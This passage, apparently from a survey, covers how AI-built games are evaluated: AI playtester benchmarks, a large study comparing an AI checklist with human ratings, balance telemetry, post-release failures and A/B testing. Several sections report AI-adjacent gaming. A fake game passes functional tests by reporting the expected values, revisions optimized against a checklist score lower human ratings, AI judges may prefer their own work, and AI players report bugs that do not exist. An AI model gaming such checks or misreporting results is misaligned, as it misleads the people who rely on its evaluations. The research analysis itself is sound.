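Later benchmarks address parts of the problem. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026) specifies in advance the situations every version of a game must demonstrate, but each version still comes with its own inputs. *GameAnything* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines replayed inputs with an AI playtester that explores freely. Of the nine earlier benchmarks in its comparison, three replay inputs and two use AI playtesters, but none does both.

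Some benchmarks run functional tests instead of judging footage, but these tests can miss failures too. Play2Evolve checked one such benchmark, GameASG-Bench, with a fake restaurant game that showed only ten colored blocks and a moving bar, with no food, counter or customers. The fake passed all 20 tests for the restaurant game, while a real generated version passed 19. Most of the tests read values that the program reports about itself, so a program can pass them by reporting the right values.

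### Learning, first impressions and simulated reviews

*PlayCraft* (Cheng, 2026) goes beyond whether a game works and measures whether it rewards practice. This resembles Togelius and Schmidhuber's idea that a good game is one a player can learn, but here the player is a language model. The model receives five images for each second of play, and the game pauses while it plans its next second of moves. It makes ten attempts of up to a minute each, and after each one it writes down lessons for the next. A second agent reads its reports and revises the game to reward practice more.

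Cheng first divides every result by the best one recorded for that version of the game. The *learning gain* is the average of the last three attempts minus the average of the first three, in percentage points. If the best result is 40 points, and a player averages 10 in the first three attempts and 24 in the last three, the averages become 25% and 60%, so the learning gain is 35 percentage points.

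Across ten games, three rounds of revision raised the average learning gain from 17.5 to 31.5 for the model and settings used to guide the revisions. With more reasoning effort, the gain rose from 12.4 to 34.3, but with a weaker model it rose only from 11.0 to 13.7. The revised games may suit only players at least as capable as the model that tested them. Part of the improvement did not require playtesting, since the first model's gain reached 23.5 when a coding agent revised the games only by analyzing their code.

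No people played these games, and Cheng notes that the similarity between the agents' learning and people's is unverified. One reason to doubt it is that a person can't stop the game after every second to think. Another is that a designer could raise the learning gain simply by making beginners fail more. More difficulty can also lower the gain. In a game about moving cans with a robotic arm, the gain fell sharply after one revision made the arm sway under load, and it ended at 16.1, down from 48.4 before the revisions.

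In Play2Evolve's human evaluation, twelve people watched clips from 30 games and scored them on five-point scales without playing them. The average score for overall quality rose from 2.38 for the first versions to 3.67 after revision, compared with 2.43 for an adapted version of Play2Code with the same token budget. Willingness to try the game rose from 2.32 to 3.56. Play2Evolve uses a video-generation model to improve art and animation, which viewers can judge well from a clip. They can tell little about how the controls feel, so these ratings measure how appealing they expect the games to be.

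Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MeepleLM*, trained a small language model to read a board game's rulebook and write the reviews that different kinds of players might give the game, so it doesn't need a playable version. They used 1,727 rulebooks and about 150,000 reviews, selected from 1.8 million. The model first identifies the relevant rules, then what they lead to during play, and finally how that feels, following the three levels of the MDA framework.

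An average rating can hide strong disagreement, so Li and colleagues divided reviewers into five types. "Narrative Architects" gave the adventure game Talisman an average rating of 7.1, while "System Purists" gave it 3.4. On 207 games that were not in its training data, MeepleLM matched real players' opinions better than commercial models such as GPT-5.1 did. In user studies of usefulness, people preferred MeepleLM's feedback 70% of the time. But these were published games, and a model that learns from what reviewers usually notice is unlikely to find a flaw like Yavalath's winning line, which players had overlooked for years.

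The six systems differ in how their developers compared them with people:

| System | What the AI judges | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| PlaytestArena | Whether listed behaviors occur | People played the games and marked the same lists |
| Play2Code | What to fix next | People replaced the AI playtester for 50 games |
| *GameCraft-Bench* | Replayed footage | People scored footage from three genres |
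| Play2Evolve | What to repair or add | People rated clips from 30 games |
| MeepleLM | How players would review a game | Published reviews and user studies |
| PlayCraft | How much a player improves | None |

None of these comparisons tested an AI's overall verdict on generated games against the ratings of people who had played them.

### A checklist against 11,794 human ratings

*AAAWorld* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, November 2026), a much larger study, made that comparison. ("AAA" is the industry's term for games with very large budgets.) Each of its 1,001 tasks requires an AI system to build an original browser game with the same core mechanics as a particular commercial PC game. The main study used 135 of these tasks, eight language models and five *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. Of 1,010 attempts, 979 produced a playable version.

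The researchers selected 63 raters from more than 1,000 volunteers, using an interview and a trial playtest. Raters watched a video of the reference game, played the generated one, and scored how close it came to the reference in quality, from 0 to 100. They did not know which model had made a game or whether it was a first version or a revision. After the researchers removed 342 outlying ratings, 11,794 remained, with at least ten for each version.

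An agent running GPT-6 Astra also tested every game. Six preliminary checks established that the game ran and that a player could start it. The agent then scored up to 41 items, such as whether the keys responded, whether the score updated and whether the game restarted cleanly. The playable versions averaged 84.8 out of 100 on this checklist and 39.9 in the human ratings.

Different averages would matter little if the checklist put the games in the right order, but it barely did:

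| Versions | Number | Rank correlation between checklist and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All playable versions | 979 | 0.174 |
| Checklist score of 80 or more | 715 | 0.025 |
| Checklist score of 90 or more | 429 | −0.078 |
| Checklist score of 95 or more | 46 | −0.351 |

Neither negative value is reliably different from zero, and correlations usually shrink when the scores cover a narrower range. But once most generated games run, a developer has to choose among these high-scoring versions. By the formula in the section on mathematics, if scores correlate with quality at 0.174, picking the top scorer among 1,000 games would gain about 0.56 standard deviations in quality, the same gain a perfect judge would get by choosing the better of two games. With a correlation of 0.025, the gain would be only 0.08.

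Disagreement among the raters explains little of the checklist's weak correlation with their ratings. Zhou and colleagues estimate the reliability of a version's average rating at 0.727, so even a perfect measure of quality would correlate with that average at about 0.85, the square root of 0.727. The estimate also implies that one person's rating would correlate at about 0.36 with the average of twelve other people's, twice the checklist's correlation. The preliminary checks were more useful than the checklist because they removed the 31 versions that did not work.

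The human ratings also have limits. The median play session lasted 73 seconds, and each version was played for an average of about 20 minutes across all its raters. Each version was a limited scene rather than a full-length game. If one player in 100 would find an exploit, twelve raters would miss it 89% of the time. The study is therefore strong evidence about how people judge a game after briefly trying it, but it provides little evidence about balance, exploits or lasting interest. Ratings were only slightly higher for longer sessions (a correlation of 0.16), which is a reason for caution about ranking games by playing time (covered in a later section).

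### Revising from checklists and from players

Zhou and colleagues then tested the effect of using these judgments to guide development. GPT-6 Astra built 15 games in each of two harnesses, which gave 30 starting versions. From each one, it made four separate series of three successive revisions, one series for each kind of feedback, for 360 revisions in all. One kind was preset instructions, such as to add a mechanic or polish the visuals. The others were the checklist report, short critiques from experienced developers, and players' average ratings with a summary of their comments. Raters scored every revision without knowing which feedback had guided it.

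The table shows the change from the first version to the last, averaged over the two harnesses:

| Feedback | Change in checklist score | Change in human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Preset instructions | +2.30 | −0.25 |
| Checklist reports | +3.97 | −3.35 |
| Developers' critiques | +2.51 | +3.21 |
| Players' ratings and comments | +2.93 | +5.06 |

Checklist reports raised the checklist score the most and were the only feedback that clearly lowered human ratings. This overoptimization appeared after only three revisions. Gao and colleagues had measured the effect using a large model in place of human judges, but here people gave the ratings.

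One likely reason is that the starting versions already scored about 88 on the checklist. The reports could therefore add only a few points, in a range where higher scores were almost unrelated to human ratings. Meanwhile, the games became less stable, less responsive and less playable. Players could report problems that the checklist does not cover well. In one racing game, the left and right steering keys were reversed, a fault that can pass a test of whether the keys respond and have different effects. The agent corrected the keys after player feedback.

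Developers' critiques produced a smaller overall gain than player feedback but fewer setbacks. A revision counted as a setback if the typical grade for stability, playability, visuals or responsiveness fell by at least one level. This happened in 18% of revisions based on developers' critiques, 26% of those based on player feedback and 40% of those based on checklist reports.

The advantage of player feedback may be smaller than the table suggests. Of the 420 ratings of the final versions based on player feedback, 159 came from people who had given feedback on earlier versions of the same game. They may have liked the final version better because they recognized their own suggestions. With all ratings included, the final versions based on player feedback scored 8.9 points higher than those based on checklist reports in one harness and 7.9 points higher in the other. Excluding the people who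 had given earlier feedback reduced these leads to 3.7 and 5.0 points, about half the original advantage on average. The 5.06-point gain in the table may be inflated for the same reason.

The experiment also used only 15 tasks and one model. Even with player feedback, the final versions averaged about 46 out of 100, and the raters' instructions described a score below 50 as clearly worse than similar games.

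### A reviewer trained on human ratings

Collecting at least ten ratings for every revision is expensive, so Zhou and colleagues trained language models to predict them. They divided the games into 205 groups for training, 25 for development and 25 for the final test, and kept all versions based on the same reference game in the same group. The larger of their two trained models looked at 16 images from a recording of a person playing and predicted the typical human score, adjusted for how generous each rater was. On the test games, it compared with untrained models as follows:

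| Reviewer | Average error in points | Rank correlation with human scores | Clear differences ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained | 30.47 | 0.380 | 77.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, untrained | 24.82 | 0.381 | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, trained on ratings | 7.45 | 0.383 | 77.4% |

The last column covers pairs of games that were made for the same task and received clearly different scores from people. Training taught the model roughly what scores people give, which reduced its average error by three quarters, but hardly changed how well it ranked new games by people's preferences.

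For example, suppose people score three games 35, 40 and 45. A judge that scores them 60, 65 and 70 is off by 25 points each time but ranks them perfectly. A judge that scores all three 40 is off by only 3.3 points on average but cannot rank them. A developer who wants to publish every game above a certain score needs a judge with small errors, while a developer who wants to pick the best of many candidates, or train a generator to prefer better ones, needs a judge that ranks well.

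A rank correlation of 0.38 is about twice the checklist's and close to what would be expected of one human rater, given the reliability estimate. The comparison is approximate because the test games were a separate sample and the scores were adjusted for raters' generosity. Still, a model looking at 16 images may rank games about as well as one person playing for a minute. Averaging more human ratings improves the result, but asking the same model again would not correct its consistent errors.

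Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model to play the games and judge its own sessions. Training cut its average error from 34.62 points to 7.85. Its ranking also improved, with the correlation rising from 0.268 to 0.322 and the share of clear differences ordered correctly rising from 61% to 70%. It still ranked games less well than the larger models did from recordings of people playing. They did not have GPT-6 Astra play the games and judge its own sessions because of the cost. Their feedback experiment did not include either trained reviewer, so it is unknown whether revising games to raise a reviewer's score would improve them or repeat what happened with the checklist.

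### Judges that prefer their own work

An AI judge can also favor work it produced. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found this *self-preference* in language models judging summaries of news articles.

The same bias could affect game development, although summarizing news is very different from making games. In the experiments with Play2Code, Play2Evolve and PlayCraft, the same model or model family both built the games and tested them during development. If a model rates its own weak idea highly, it may not report the problem when it plays the resulting game.

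The agent that applied the checklist in *AAAWorld* showed no sign of self-preference. It ran GPT-6 Astra, yet in two of three groups of tasks it scored games made by a competing model, Opus 5.5, higher than Astra's. People gave Astra's games the higher average in all three groups, though the lead in the third was small enough to be chance. So when the agent ranked the two models differently from people, it favored the competitor. This result may not apply to broader judgments of quality, because checking whether a key works leaves less room for taste than deciding which of two games is better.

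A developer can look for the bias by using judges from different companies. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash score the same games, all written by GPT-5.4. The judges passed the Play2Code games on 72.3%, 70.8% and 75.4% of the items, respectively, and all three ranked the three methods of making games in the same order. GPT-5.5 thus did not give unusually high scores to games from its own family of models. Judges from different companies can still share an error. For the boxing game, two AI judges' item scores correlated at 0.945, but Play2Evolve's developers point out that this does not show whether players would agree with either judge.

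## Records of live play and what releases have revealed

Once a game is public, its developers no longer have to predict how people will play it, because telemetry covers far more play than any test. But telemetry records only what people did, not why.

### What the software records

Each time something happens, the software can save a line with the time, the player, the version of the game and the event. A match starts, a character dies at a certain spot, or a player buys a sword or closes the program. Developers combine millions of these lines into a few rates:

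- *Win rate* is the share of a character's matches that its side wins.
- *Pick rate* is the share of matches in which somebody chooses the character.
- *Ban rate* is the share of matches in which somebody excludes the character beforehand, in games that allow this.
- A *quitting point* is the last place a player reached before leaving for good.

Rates cover only what someone has thought to measure. The developers of SpaceMolt, an online space game played by AI agents, therefore also read automatic daily summaries of chat, events, forum posts and the economy. With about 700 agents online at a time and 272,000 chat messages, they could not follow everything directly. In the summaries they noticed agents doing things that nobody had designed and that were neither bugs nor exploits.

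### One developer's published rules

In League of Legends, two teams of five players each control a character, called a champion, and players can ban some champions before the match. Riot Games' */dev* (2019), a column by the game's development team, gives numerical rules for deciding which champions are too strong or too weak. The team hoped that players who disliked a change would at least understand the reason for it. The rules treat four groups of players separately:

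| Group | Players | Too strong | Too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Everyone below the top 10% | Win rate above 54.5%, falling to 52.5% for champions that players often ban | Win rate below 49% |
| Skilled | The top 10%, except the very best | Win rate above 54%, falling to 52% | Win rate below 49% |
| Elite | The top 0.1% | Ban rate above 45% | Presence below 5% |
| Professional | Five major leagues | Presence above 90% in one patch, or 80% in consecutive patches | Presence below 5% |

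*Presence* is the pick rate and ban rate combined. In the Average and Skilled groups, the upper limit on win rate starts to fall once a champion's ban rate exceeds the average for all champions, about 7%, and reaches its lowest value at five times that average. If the limit falls in a straight line, a champion that the Average group bans in 21% of matches is too strong when it wins more than 53.5% of its matches in that group.

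Riot weakens a champion (a *nerf*) if it is too strong in any one of four groups of players, but strengthens it (a *buff*) only if it is too weak in all four. New champions are exempt for about a month because players are still learning to use and oppose them. Riot considers a champion's popularity only at the highest levels of play, where it trusts players to choose what wins. At other levels, people keep playing favorites such as Yasuo and Lee Sin regardless of how well those champions perform.

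These rules show which champion needs attention but not what to change. Designers still have to find out why it is too strong and weaken it without spoiling what people like about it. They also estimate how far the change will move the win rate and compare the estimate with the result after the patch.

### How many matches a threshold needs

In a 2020 update in its */dev* column, Riot Games lowered the upper limits on champion win rates in League of Legends by half a percentage point for average and skilled players. Measuring a win rate to within half a point, with 95% confidence, takes about 38,000 matches. The game then had 148 champions, and ten appear in each match, so it would take about 570,000 matches for a typical champion to appear in 38,000.

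With less data, luck produces false alarms. If all 148 champions had a true win rate of 50% and the team had only 500 games of each, about three would exceed 54.5% by chance. Those champions' win rates would probably drop in the next patch even if the designers did nothing, so a nerf could appear to have worked when it had no effect.

Riot originally used ban rates to identify overpowered champions in the Elite group because the group was too small for reliable win rates. But players also ban champions because they find them annoying. According to Dot Esports' *Riot is changing its criteria for how League champs are considered overpowered*, lead gameplay designer Mark Yetter said the old method caught popular, frustrating champions but missed strong ones in classes that players seldom ban. Riot expanded the group from the top 0.1% of players to the top 0.5%, which provided enough matches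 to add a win-rate test.

A champion's abilities are the same for everyone, so a nerf meant for professionals also affects beginners. Riot relaxed its limits for professional play in 2020 because such nerfs frustrated other players without reliably making professional play more varied. In one patch that June, 98% of champions counted as viable across all groups combined, but only 36% did in professional play.

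Riot also reported that fewer champions crossed its limits in 2020 than in 2019. Because the team used those limits to choose its changes, this is good evidence that it enforced them but weaker evidence that players found the game fairer. Popular champions that won 52% to 53% of their games, close to the limits, became a new problem. The designers decided against tightening the limits again and looked for other ways to make the choice of champion less predictable.

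### Where judgment overrides the numbers

Riot Games' */dev* column for Wild Rift, the mobile version of League of Legends, gives examples of how designers use win rates. They would probably buff Xayah if she won 46% of her games at every level, but would probably leave Lee Sin alone at 47%. Champions like Lee Sin take great skill to play and can be very punishing when they are strong, so the designers accept a win rate below 50%.

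Blizzard, the developer of the digital card game Hearthstone, once changed a card because of players' opinions of it rather than its results. Its *26.6.2 Patch Notes* describe the metagame as healthy, with competitive options for most classes, but announce an increase in one card's in-game cost because it was the biggest "sentiment outlier", meaning that players' feelings about it stood out from their feelings about other cards.

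Frequent corrections also burden players, who have to relearn the game. In an interview for Sheep Esports' *Riot Phroxzon* (2026), Matthew Leung-Harrison, the lead gameplay designer of League of Legends, said the number of changes in 2025 had felt like too much for players. The team planned fewer changes for the next season.

### Win rates that point the wrong way

Adding up everyone's matches can reverse a comparison. Suppose that players have used two characters, X and Y, in 1,000 games each:

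| Character | Wins by experts | Wins by novices | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 440 of 800 (55%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 530 of 1,000 (53%) |
| Y | 114 of 200 (57%) | 376 of 800 (47%) | 490 of 1,000 (49%) |

Y does better than X with experts and with novices, yet its overall win rate is 4 points lower. Experts win more often with either character, and they mostly play X. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. (In real data, samples this small could produce a two-point difference by luck, so the example treats the percentages as exact.)

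A developer who looked only at the last column might strengthen Y, which is already the better character. The developer could instead compare the characters within each group, as Riot does, or compare them using the same mix of players. With equal numbers of experts and novices, X would win 50% of games and Y 52%.

Even when players are grouped by general skill, some have practiced a champion for years while others are new to it. Suppose a champion wins 56% of its games with such specialists and 46% with newcomers. If specialists play 80% of its games, its win rate is 54%. If a new costume then attracts newcomers until they play half the games, the win rate falls to 51%, although the champion is as strong as before. Riot knows that some champions do much better with experienced players, but leaves this out of its rules to avoid punishing practice. It expects a champion that is too strong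 when experts play it to show up in elite bans or professional picks.

Players who quit also distort the record. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 players who start a level quit the game there, but only 2% of those who reach the next level quit. The second level may be just as hard, but the players most likely to fail it have already left.

Developers can adjust for skill, experience and anything else they have recorded, but not for differences they don't know about. Only random assignment, which the next section covers, accounts for both kinds of difference.

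### Magic cards that changed late

Companies sometimes publish their own accounts of what went wrong after a release. Four causes recur in these accounts: changes made late in development, rare combinations, interactions between players, and strategies that spread once someone finds them. Most failures involve more than one of these causes.

Wizards of the Coast tests new cards for its trading card game Magic: The Gathering before printing them, but in 2019 it released Oko, Thief of Crowns without realizing how strong the card was. Oko could turn an opponent's best cards into ordinary elk. Bryan Hawley, who led the team responsible for the power of new cards, explains the mistake in *Play Design Lessons Learned*. Earlier versions of Oko got most of their power from stealing the opponent's cards, which was even less fun to face. The team lost track of the card's strength during a series of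 late redesigns. It had tested a great deal, but it was also adjusting costs and redesigning other cards at the time.

Players made the card Oko dominant within weeks. Wizards of the Coast's *November 18, 2019, Banned and Restricted Announcement* (2019) reports that almost 70% of the decks at one major tournament included it. Decks built around Oko won about 53% of their matches against other kinds of deck in high-ranked online play, even though opponents were preparing specifically to beat them.

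That figure leaves out matches between two decks of the same kind, which always produce one win and one loss. If a deck won 53% of its other matches, but 70% of its opponents were using the same deck, its overall win rate would be only 50.9%. A developer watching the overall win rate could overlook a dominant deck because so many people were playing it.

The publisher could not rewrite cards that people already owned, so it banned Oko from Standard, the format that uses recent cards. It also banned two other cards that made decks like Oko's too strong. One of these, Veil of Summer, came from the designers' practice of printing answers to strategies that might become a problem, and Hawley lists it among the safeguards that became problems themselves. Star City Games' *Oko, Thief of Crowns, Nexus of Fate Banned In Pioneer* reports that the publisher also banned Oko from Pioneer, a format with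 a larger pool of cards, where one type of Oko deck was winning nearly 60% of its matches against other decks.

The mistake with Nadu, Winged Wisdom, in 2024 is easier to trace. Michael Majors, the lead designer of the set that included the card, explains it in Wizards of the Coast's *On Banning Nadu, Winged Wisdom in Modern*. For almost all of development, Nadu gave its owner an extra card when an opponent targeted one of the owner's cards. After playtesting ended, colleagues worried about another of Nadu's abilities in Commander, a popular casual format. Majors removed that ability and rewrote the card to give Commander players something to build a deck around.

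The new version also rewarded players for targeting their own creatures, and older cards such as Shuko let them do so repeatedly without using any resources. A player with both cards could draw an entire deck. Majors and the last group of colleagues who saw the card missed the combination, and nobody played with the final version before it went to print. Players found the combination while the publisher was still revealing the new cards.

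The first Nadu decks were clumsy, and the card did not yet seem to need a ban. Then professionals preparing for a major tournament replaced a weak card with a complicated loop of moves that could overcome almost any defense. Their decks won 59% of their matches at the tournament, and one of them won it. Nadu has done less well since, partly because the loop takes too long to play within the online time limit.

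Wizards of the Coast banned Nadu partly for its win rate and partly because its loop created extremely long turns that opponents had to sit through. According to GamesRadar+'s *Wizards of the Coast admit MTG Modern Horizons 3's Nadu was a "design mistake"*, the card stayed legal for over two months despite pressure from players. MTG Wiki dates the ban to August 26, 2024. Wizards then changed the timing of its ban announcements so that bans would disrupt fewer competitions. Majors resolved to choose a familiar design whenever a new one's effects remained unclear.

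### A bug that only rich players could use

Players of the action game Diablo III could trade gold and equipment through auction houses, one of which used real money. In 2013, the game's developer, Blizzard, released a patch in the Americas that raised the maximum stack of gold from 1 million to 10 million. The change exposed an error in the code for canceled auctions.

Game Developer's *Diablo III economy broken by an integer overflow bug* reports that a player listed 6 billion gold for sale, but the game deducted only 1.7 billion. When the player canceled the auction, the game returned the full 6 billion, a profit of more than 4 billion. These figures are consistent with a program that stores the amount in 32 binary digits and so starts again from zero after about 4.29 billion, since 6 billion minus 4.29 billion is about 1.7 billion.

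Few players had the billions of gold needed to trigger this, so a tester with an ordinary account could have canceled auctions all day without seeing anything wrong. Once someone found the method, it was easy to copy. A popular streamer demonstrated it to viewers, and other streamers did the same.

According to Blizzard's account, reprinted by PC Invasion, the company took the auction houses in the Americas offline as soon as it confirmed the bug and released a fix in every region by the end of the day. It found that 415 players had used the exploit for personal gain.

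Dealing with the extra gold took longer. Blizzard kept the auction houses closed while it checked every transaction from the period, and Tom's Hardware's *Diablo 3 Auction Houses Down At Least Another 24 Hours* reports that they were still closed on Thursday. Blizzard banned the accounts involved or restored them to an earlier state, rather than restoring the whole game to its state before the patch, which would have erased everyone's progress since then. By the time of its statement, it had recovered more than 85% of the excess gold.

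### A disease that left its dungeon

In September 2005, Blizzard added a difficult dungeon to World of Warcraft, an online game with millions of players. During the final battle, players could catch a contagious disease that slowly killed them but also harmed the boss, who drank their blood. The designers meant the disease to stay inside the dungeon.

In PC Gamer's *How Blizzard coped with World of Warcraft's blood plague*, three of the game's makers explain how the disease reached its cities. Some players fight alongside pets, which they can dismiss and call back later. The designers had forgotten to remove the disease from dismissed pets, so a player who called an infected pet back in a city infected everyone nearby. Thousands of characters died. An outbreak ended once it had killed everyone in a city, but another began when players returned.

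Testing the boss fight alone would have missed this, because the harm began only when a player carried the disease to a crowd. Geoff Goodman, who designed the dungeon's boss fights, recalls in GamesRadar+'s *There was just a panic* that he first took it for a niche bug, because catching the disease on a pet, dismissing the pet and summoning it again seemed like a lot of work. Any one player was probably unlikely to do this, but a single infected pet was enough to start an outbreak.

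Some players then spread the disease on purpose by infecting themselves and teleporting to other cities. Others stayed in the wilderness and warned people not to return to town. Blizzard noticed the outbreak almost immediately, but it took days to find the cause and nearly a month to fix the problem completely by making pets immune.

### A case from an AI-written game

Similar accounts from games written by AI are still scarce. The most detailed one comes from SpaceMolt, a game that AI agents also play, which opened in January 2026. SpaceMolt's *Eighteen Days in the Cosmos* (2026) states that AI wrote about 98% of the code, while people designed the systems and set the priorities. An audit on the fourth day led to fixes for 28 critical problems, including combat exploits. The developers compare the agents to thousands of testers working around the clock.

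The failure was in the game's economy. SpaceMolt's *We Built an Economy in Six Days* (2026) describes how the developers opened a market in February and gave each space station an automatic manager with a million credits. Each manager calculated which materials its station needed and offered to buy them. Some stations needed an alloy that no player could yet make, so their managers placed large standing orders for it at generous prices.

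Within a day, such orders had tied up 80% of every station's assets, leaving no money for the ore that players were actually mining. Each rule worked as written, and the problem appeared only when managers and players shared a market. The developers changed the rules so that a manager halves any order that goes unfilled for too long and spends the freed money elsewhere. They also split orders into three price levels, and money was moving again within a few hours.

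The repair was quick partly because the developers treat live play as their main test. *Behind the Scenes*, an account by one of the developers (cahaseler, 2026), reports that bugs in core systems surface within minutes and that a fix can follow in under an hour. The developers then have the AI write an automatic test for each bug players encountered, so that it does not come back unnoticed. Players' reports need checking because AI players often describe bugs that don't exist.

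After one update, SpaceMolt's server froze exactly 17 minutes after each restart, so every attempted repair took 17 minutes to check, and the work lasted about a day. Reading the code instead was impractical. By the time SpaceMolt published *200k Lines of Go*, the server had 220,000 lines, and people had read almost none of them.

Players also kept finding strategies that the developers hadn't expected. SpaceMolt's *Dispatches from the Void* mentions a captain with one ship who captured every pirate boss's flagship, and then the replacements. The developers responded by changing how pirates build, crew and fuel their fleets.

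cahaseler would not recommend this way of testing where the stakes are high. SpaceMolt is a side project, and its AI players do not get frustrated as people do. Some of them treated the repeated freezes as part of the story. The case shows that AI-written rules can fail in the same way as rules written by people, but it says little about how a paying human audience would react.

*Nitzan from Daylight hacked our vibe-coded minesweeper* (Bukchin, 2026) describes a small case with a human player. Bukchin's company used AI to write a version of the puzzle game Minesweeper with a public ranking, mainly as marketing. A player who worked in computer security easily broke the ranking system and offered to explain its weaknesses in return for seeing her name on the game's page. A less friendly player could have exploited them without telling anyone.

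### Failures that leave no story

These accounts show that each kind of failure is possible, and they often explain how it happens. They cannot show how common such failures are or how well testing works, because problems that testers catch rarely become news. If one studio's games contain 100 serious flaws before testing and its testers find 95, while another studio's games contain five and its testers find none, the public sees five failures from each.

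Majors describes one such catch in his article on Nadu. An early version of Amped Raptor, another card in the same set, enabled a deck that was not too strong but took very long turns and was no fun to play. After several small changes failed, the team redesigned the card. Players might never have heard about this catch if Nadu had not gone wrong.

The missing successes also make it hard to judge causes. Both Magic cards changed late in development, but the risk of late changes can't be estimated from these two failures alone. Majors writes that last-minute checks by various departments are a normal part of every release, and nobody has published a count of the late changes that did no harm. Two failures among ten late changes would be a reason to stop making them, while two among a thousand might be acceptable given the improvements the others brought.

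The published cases also favor failures that were sudden, visible and easy to explain. Developers may never learn of an exploit that a few players keep to themselves. A game that players find slightly dull loses them gradually, with no single breakdown, and its developers have little reason to write about it.

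## Experiments on live players

An *A/B test* assigns live players at random to different versions of a game and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, the groups differ only by chance in skill, patience and all other traits, including ones nobody recorded. If the groups' behavior differs by more than chance can explain, the version probably caused the difference.

A test on live players doesn't show which part of a version caused the result. *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* describes website tests meant to show which buttons and page layouts users liked. The results mostly reflected how fast each page loaded. A game version with richer art could likewise lose players because it loads slowly, even if everyone who waits for it prefers it.

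### How many players a test needs

Suppose that 40% of players come back the next day, and a developer hopes that a change will raise this to 41%. The number of players needed for each version is about

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the current rate and d is the difference to detect. Here that is 16 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.01², or 38,400 players per version.

The 16 comes from two conventions. Developers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, so the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, so the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that, or 2.8 in all. The standard error is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives n = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d², where 2 × 2.8² is roughly 16.

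| Rise in retention from 40% | Players per version |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 38,400 |
| 2 points | 9,600 |
| 5 points | 1,536 |
| 10 points | 384 |

Most generated games will never attract the 76,800 players needed in the first row. A smaller test can miss a real improvement or exaggerate it. With 1,000 players per version, a difference must reach about 4.3 points to be significant, so if the true improvement is one point, any test that detects it will exaggerate it at least fourfold.

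*Getting Humans to do Quantum Optimization* (2015) describes a test of more typical size. The makers of Quantum Moves, a game in which players help with physics research, expected about 500 new players from an event in August 2013. They planned four versions, with levels either locked or open and with or without badges. At best, the test could compare 250 players with badges to 250 without, enough to detect a difference in retention of about 12 percentage points. On the day of the event, server problems probably kept many invited players from logging in.

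### Easier games, longer play

Educational games on popular websites attract enough players for much larger tests. Lomas, Patel and colleagues, in *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments* (2013), used Battleship Numberline, in which players sink ships by estimating numbers. In one form, players type the position of a ship shown on a number line. In the other, the game gives them the position of a hidden submarine, such as 20 on a line from 0 to 100, and they click on that spot. Nobody wins or loses, and players can stop whenever they like. Most of the study's players were pupils playing during school hours.

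Game designers often expect people to play longest at moderate difficulty. The first experiment tested this in 10,478 sessions by varying the type of target and how far off an estimate could be and still hit it:

| Error allowed, as a share of the line | Estimates that hit | Estimates per session | Seconds played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 29% | 12.6 | 60.9 |
| 5% | 43% | 14.6 | 66.5 |
| 10% | 63% | 17.0 | 71.6 |

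People played longer when the game was easier. The second experiment, with 69,642 sessions, added much larger targets, up to 40% of the line. Players did not lose interest in these, although Lomas and colleagues had expected them to be too easy. Longer time limits also increased play. Variety mattered too. Skilled players who received 45 different fractions played more than those who received 15 easy ones, even though the larger set was harder.

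Lomas and colleagues then looked at learning. Among 1,392 players who had made more than 30 decimal estimates, those with large targets improved more slowly over their first 30 tries, a result the researchers called troubling. The versions that kept people playing longest thus seemed to teach them least per attempt.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on playing time. The experiment assigned target sizes at random, but players chose whether to stay for 30 tries. Small targets drove more players away, so those who remained may have been keener to learn. The share of less skilled players differed by only two percentage points between the groups, which rules out a difference in skill as the explanation but not a difference in motivation. Players with large targets also made more attempts, which could make up for some of the slower learning.

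Dropouts can distort even a randomized test, as the comparison of the two target types shows. People played for an average of 73 seconds with ships and 60 with submarines, but these averages exclude anyone who quit before finishing one estimate. There were 4,882 ship sessions and 5,596 submarine sessions, a gap that Lomas and colleagues attribute to these early departures. If the 714 missing ship sessions are counted as zero seconds, the ship average falls to 64 seconds and most of the difference disappears.

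The experiment also randomized versions by session rather than by person. Many pupils quit and started again, and those who did could receive a different version. Lomas and colleagues regard this as a further sign of which versions players preferred. But it also means that the 10,478 sessions came from a smaller number of people, so the experiment provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

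Earlier A/B tests by Andersen and colleagues, which Lomas and colleagues summarize, contradicted some designers' expectations. Music made no significant difference to how long people played, celebratory animations helped somewhat, and optional bonus coins made people play much less.

### Choice, novelty and suspense

In *Is difficulty overrated?*, Lomas and colleagues ran three experiments on an online educational game to revisit why so many people seek out difficulty if it drives players away. In the first, with 10,472 sessions, some players chose their own difficulty while others received one at random. Players who chose their difficulty played longest at a moderate level, but those who had no choice played longest when the game was easiest.

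Being able to choose may make a challenge more appealing. However, the experiment randomized only whether people could choose a level. Those who picked a moderate level may have been more confident or more interested in mathematics, and might have played longer at any level.

The second experiment (5,065 sessions) varied how much new material players saw, and a moderate amount worked best. In the third (6,511 sessions), people played longer when games were close and the outcome stayed uncertain. Given the three experiments, some of the appeal of hard games may come from variety and suspense, which easy games can also have.

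### Searching a large space of designs

The larger Battleship experiment had 28,800 possible combinations of settings and player ability, or fewer than three sessions for each. It could show the average effect of target size, but could not test every complete design. *Bayesian optimization* uses the results of each test to decide which design to try next:

1. Researchers try a few designs and record how long people play each one.
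2. A statistical model predicts the playing time for every possible design and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes that similar designs will give similar results.
3. The program picks a design that has a high prediction, a very uncertain one, or some of both.
4. People play that design, the model updates its predictions, and the cycle repeats.

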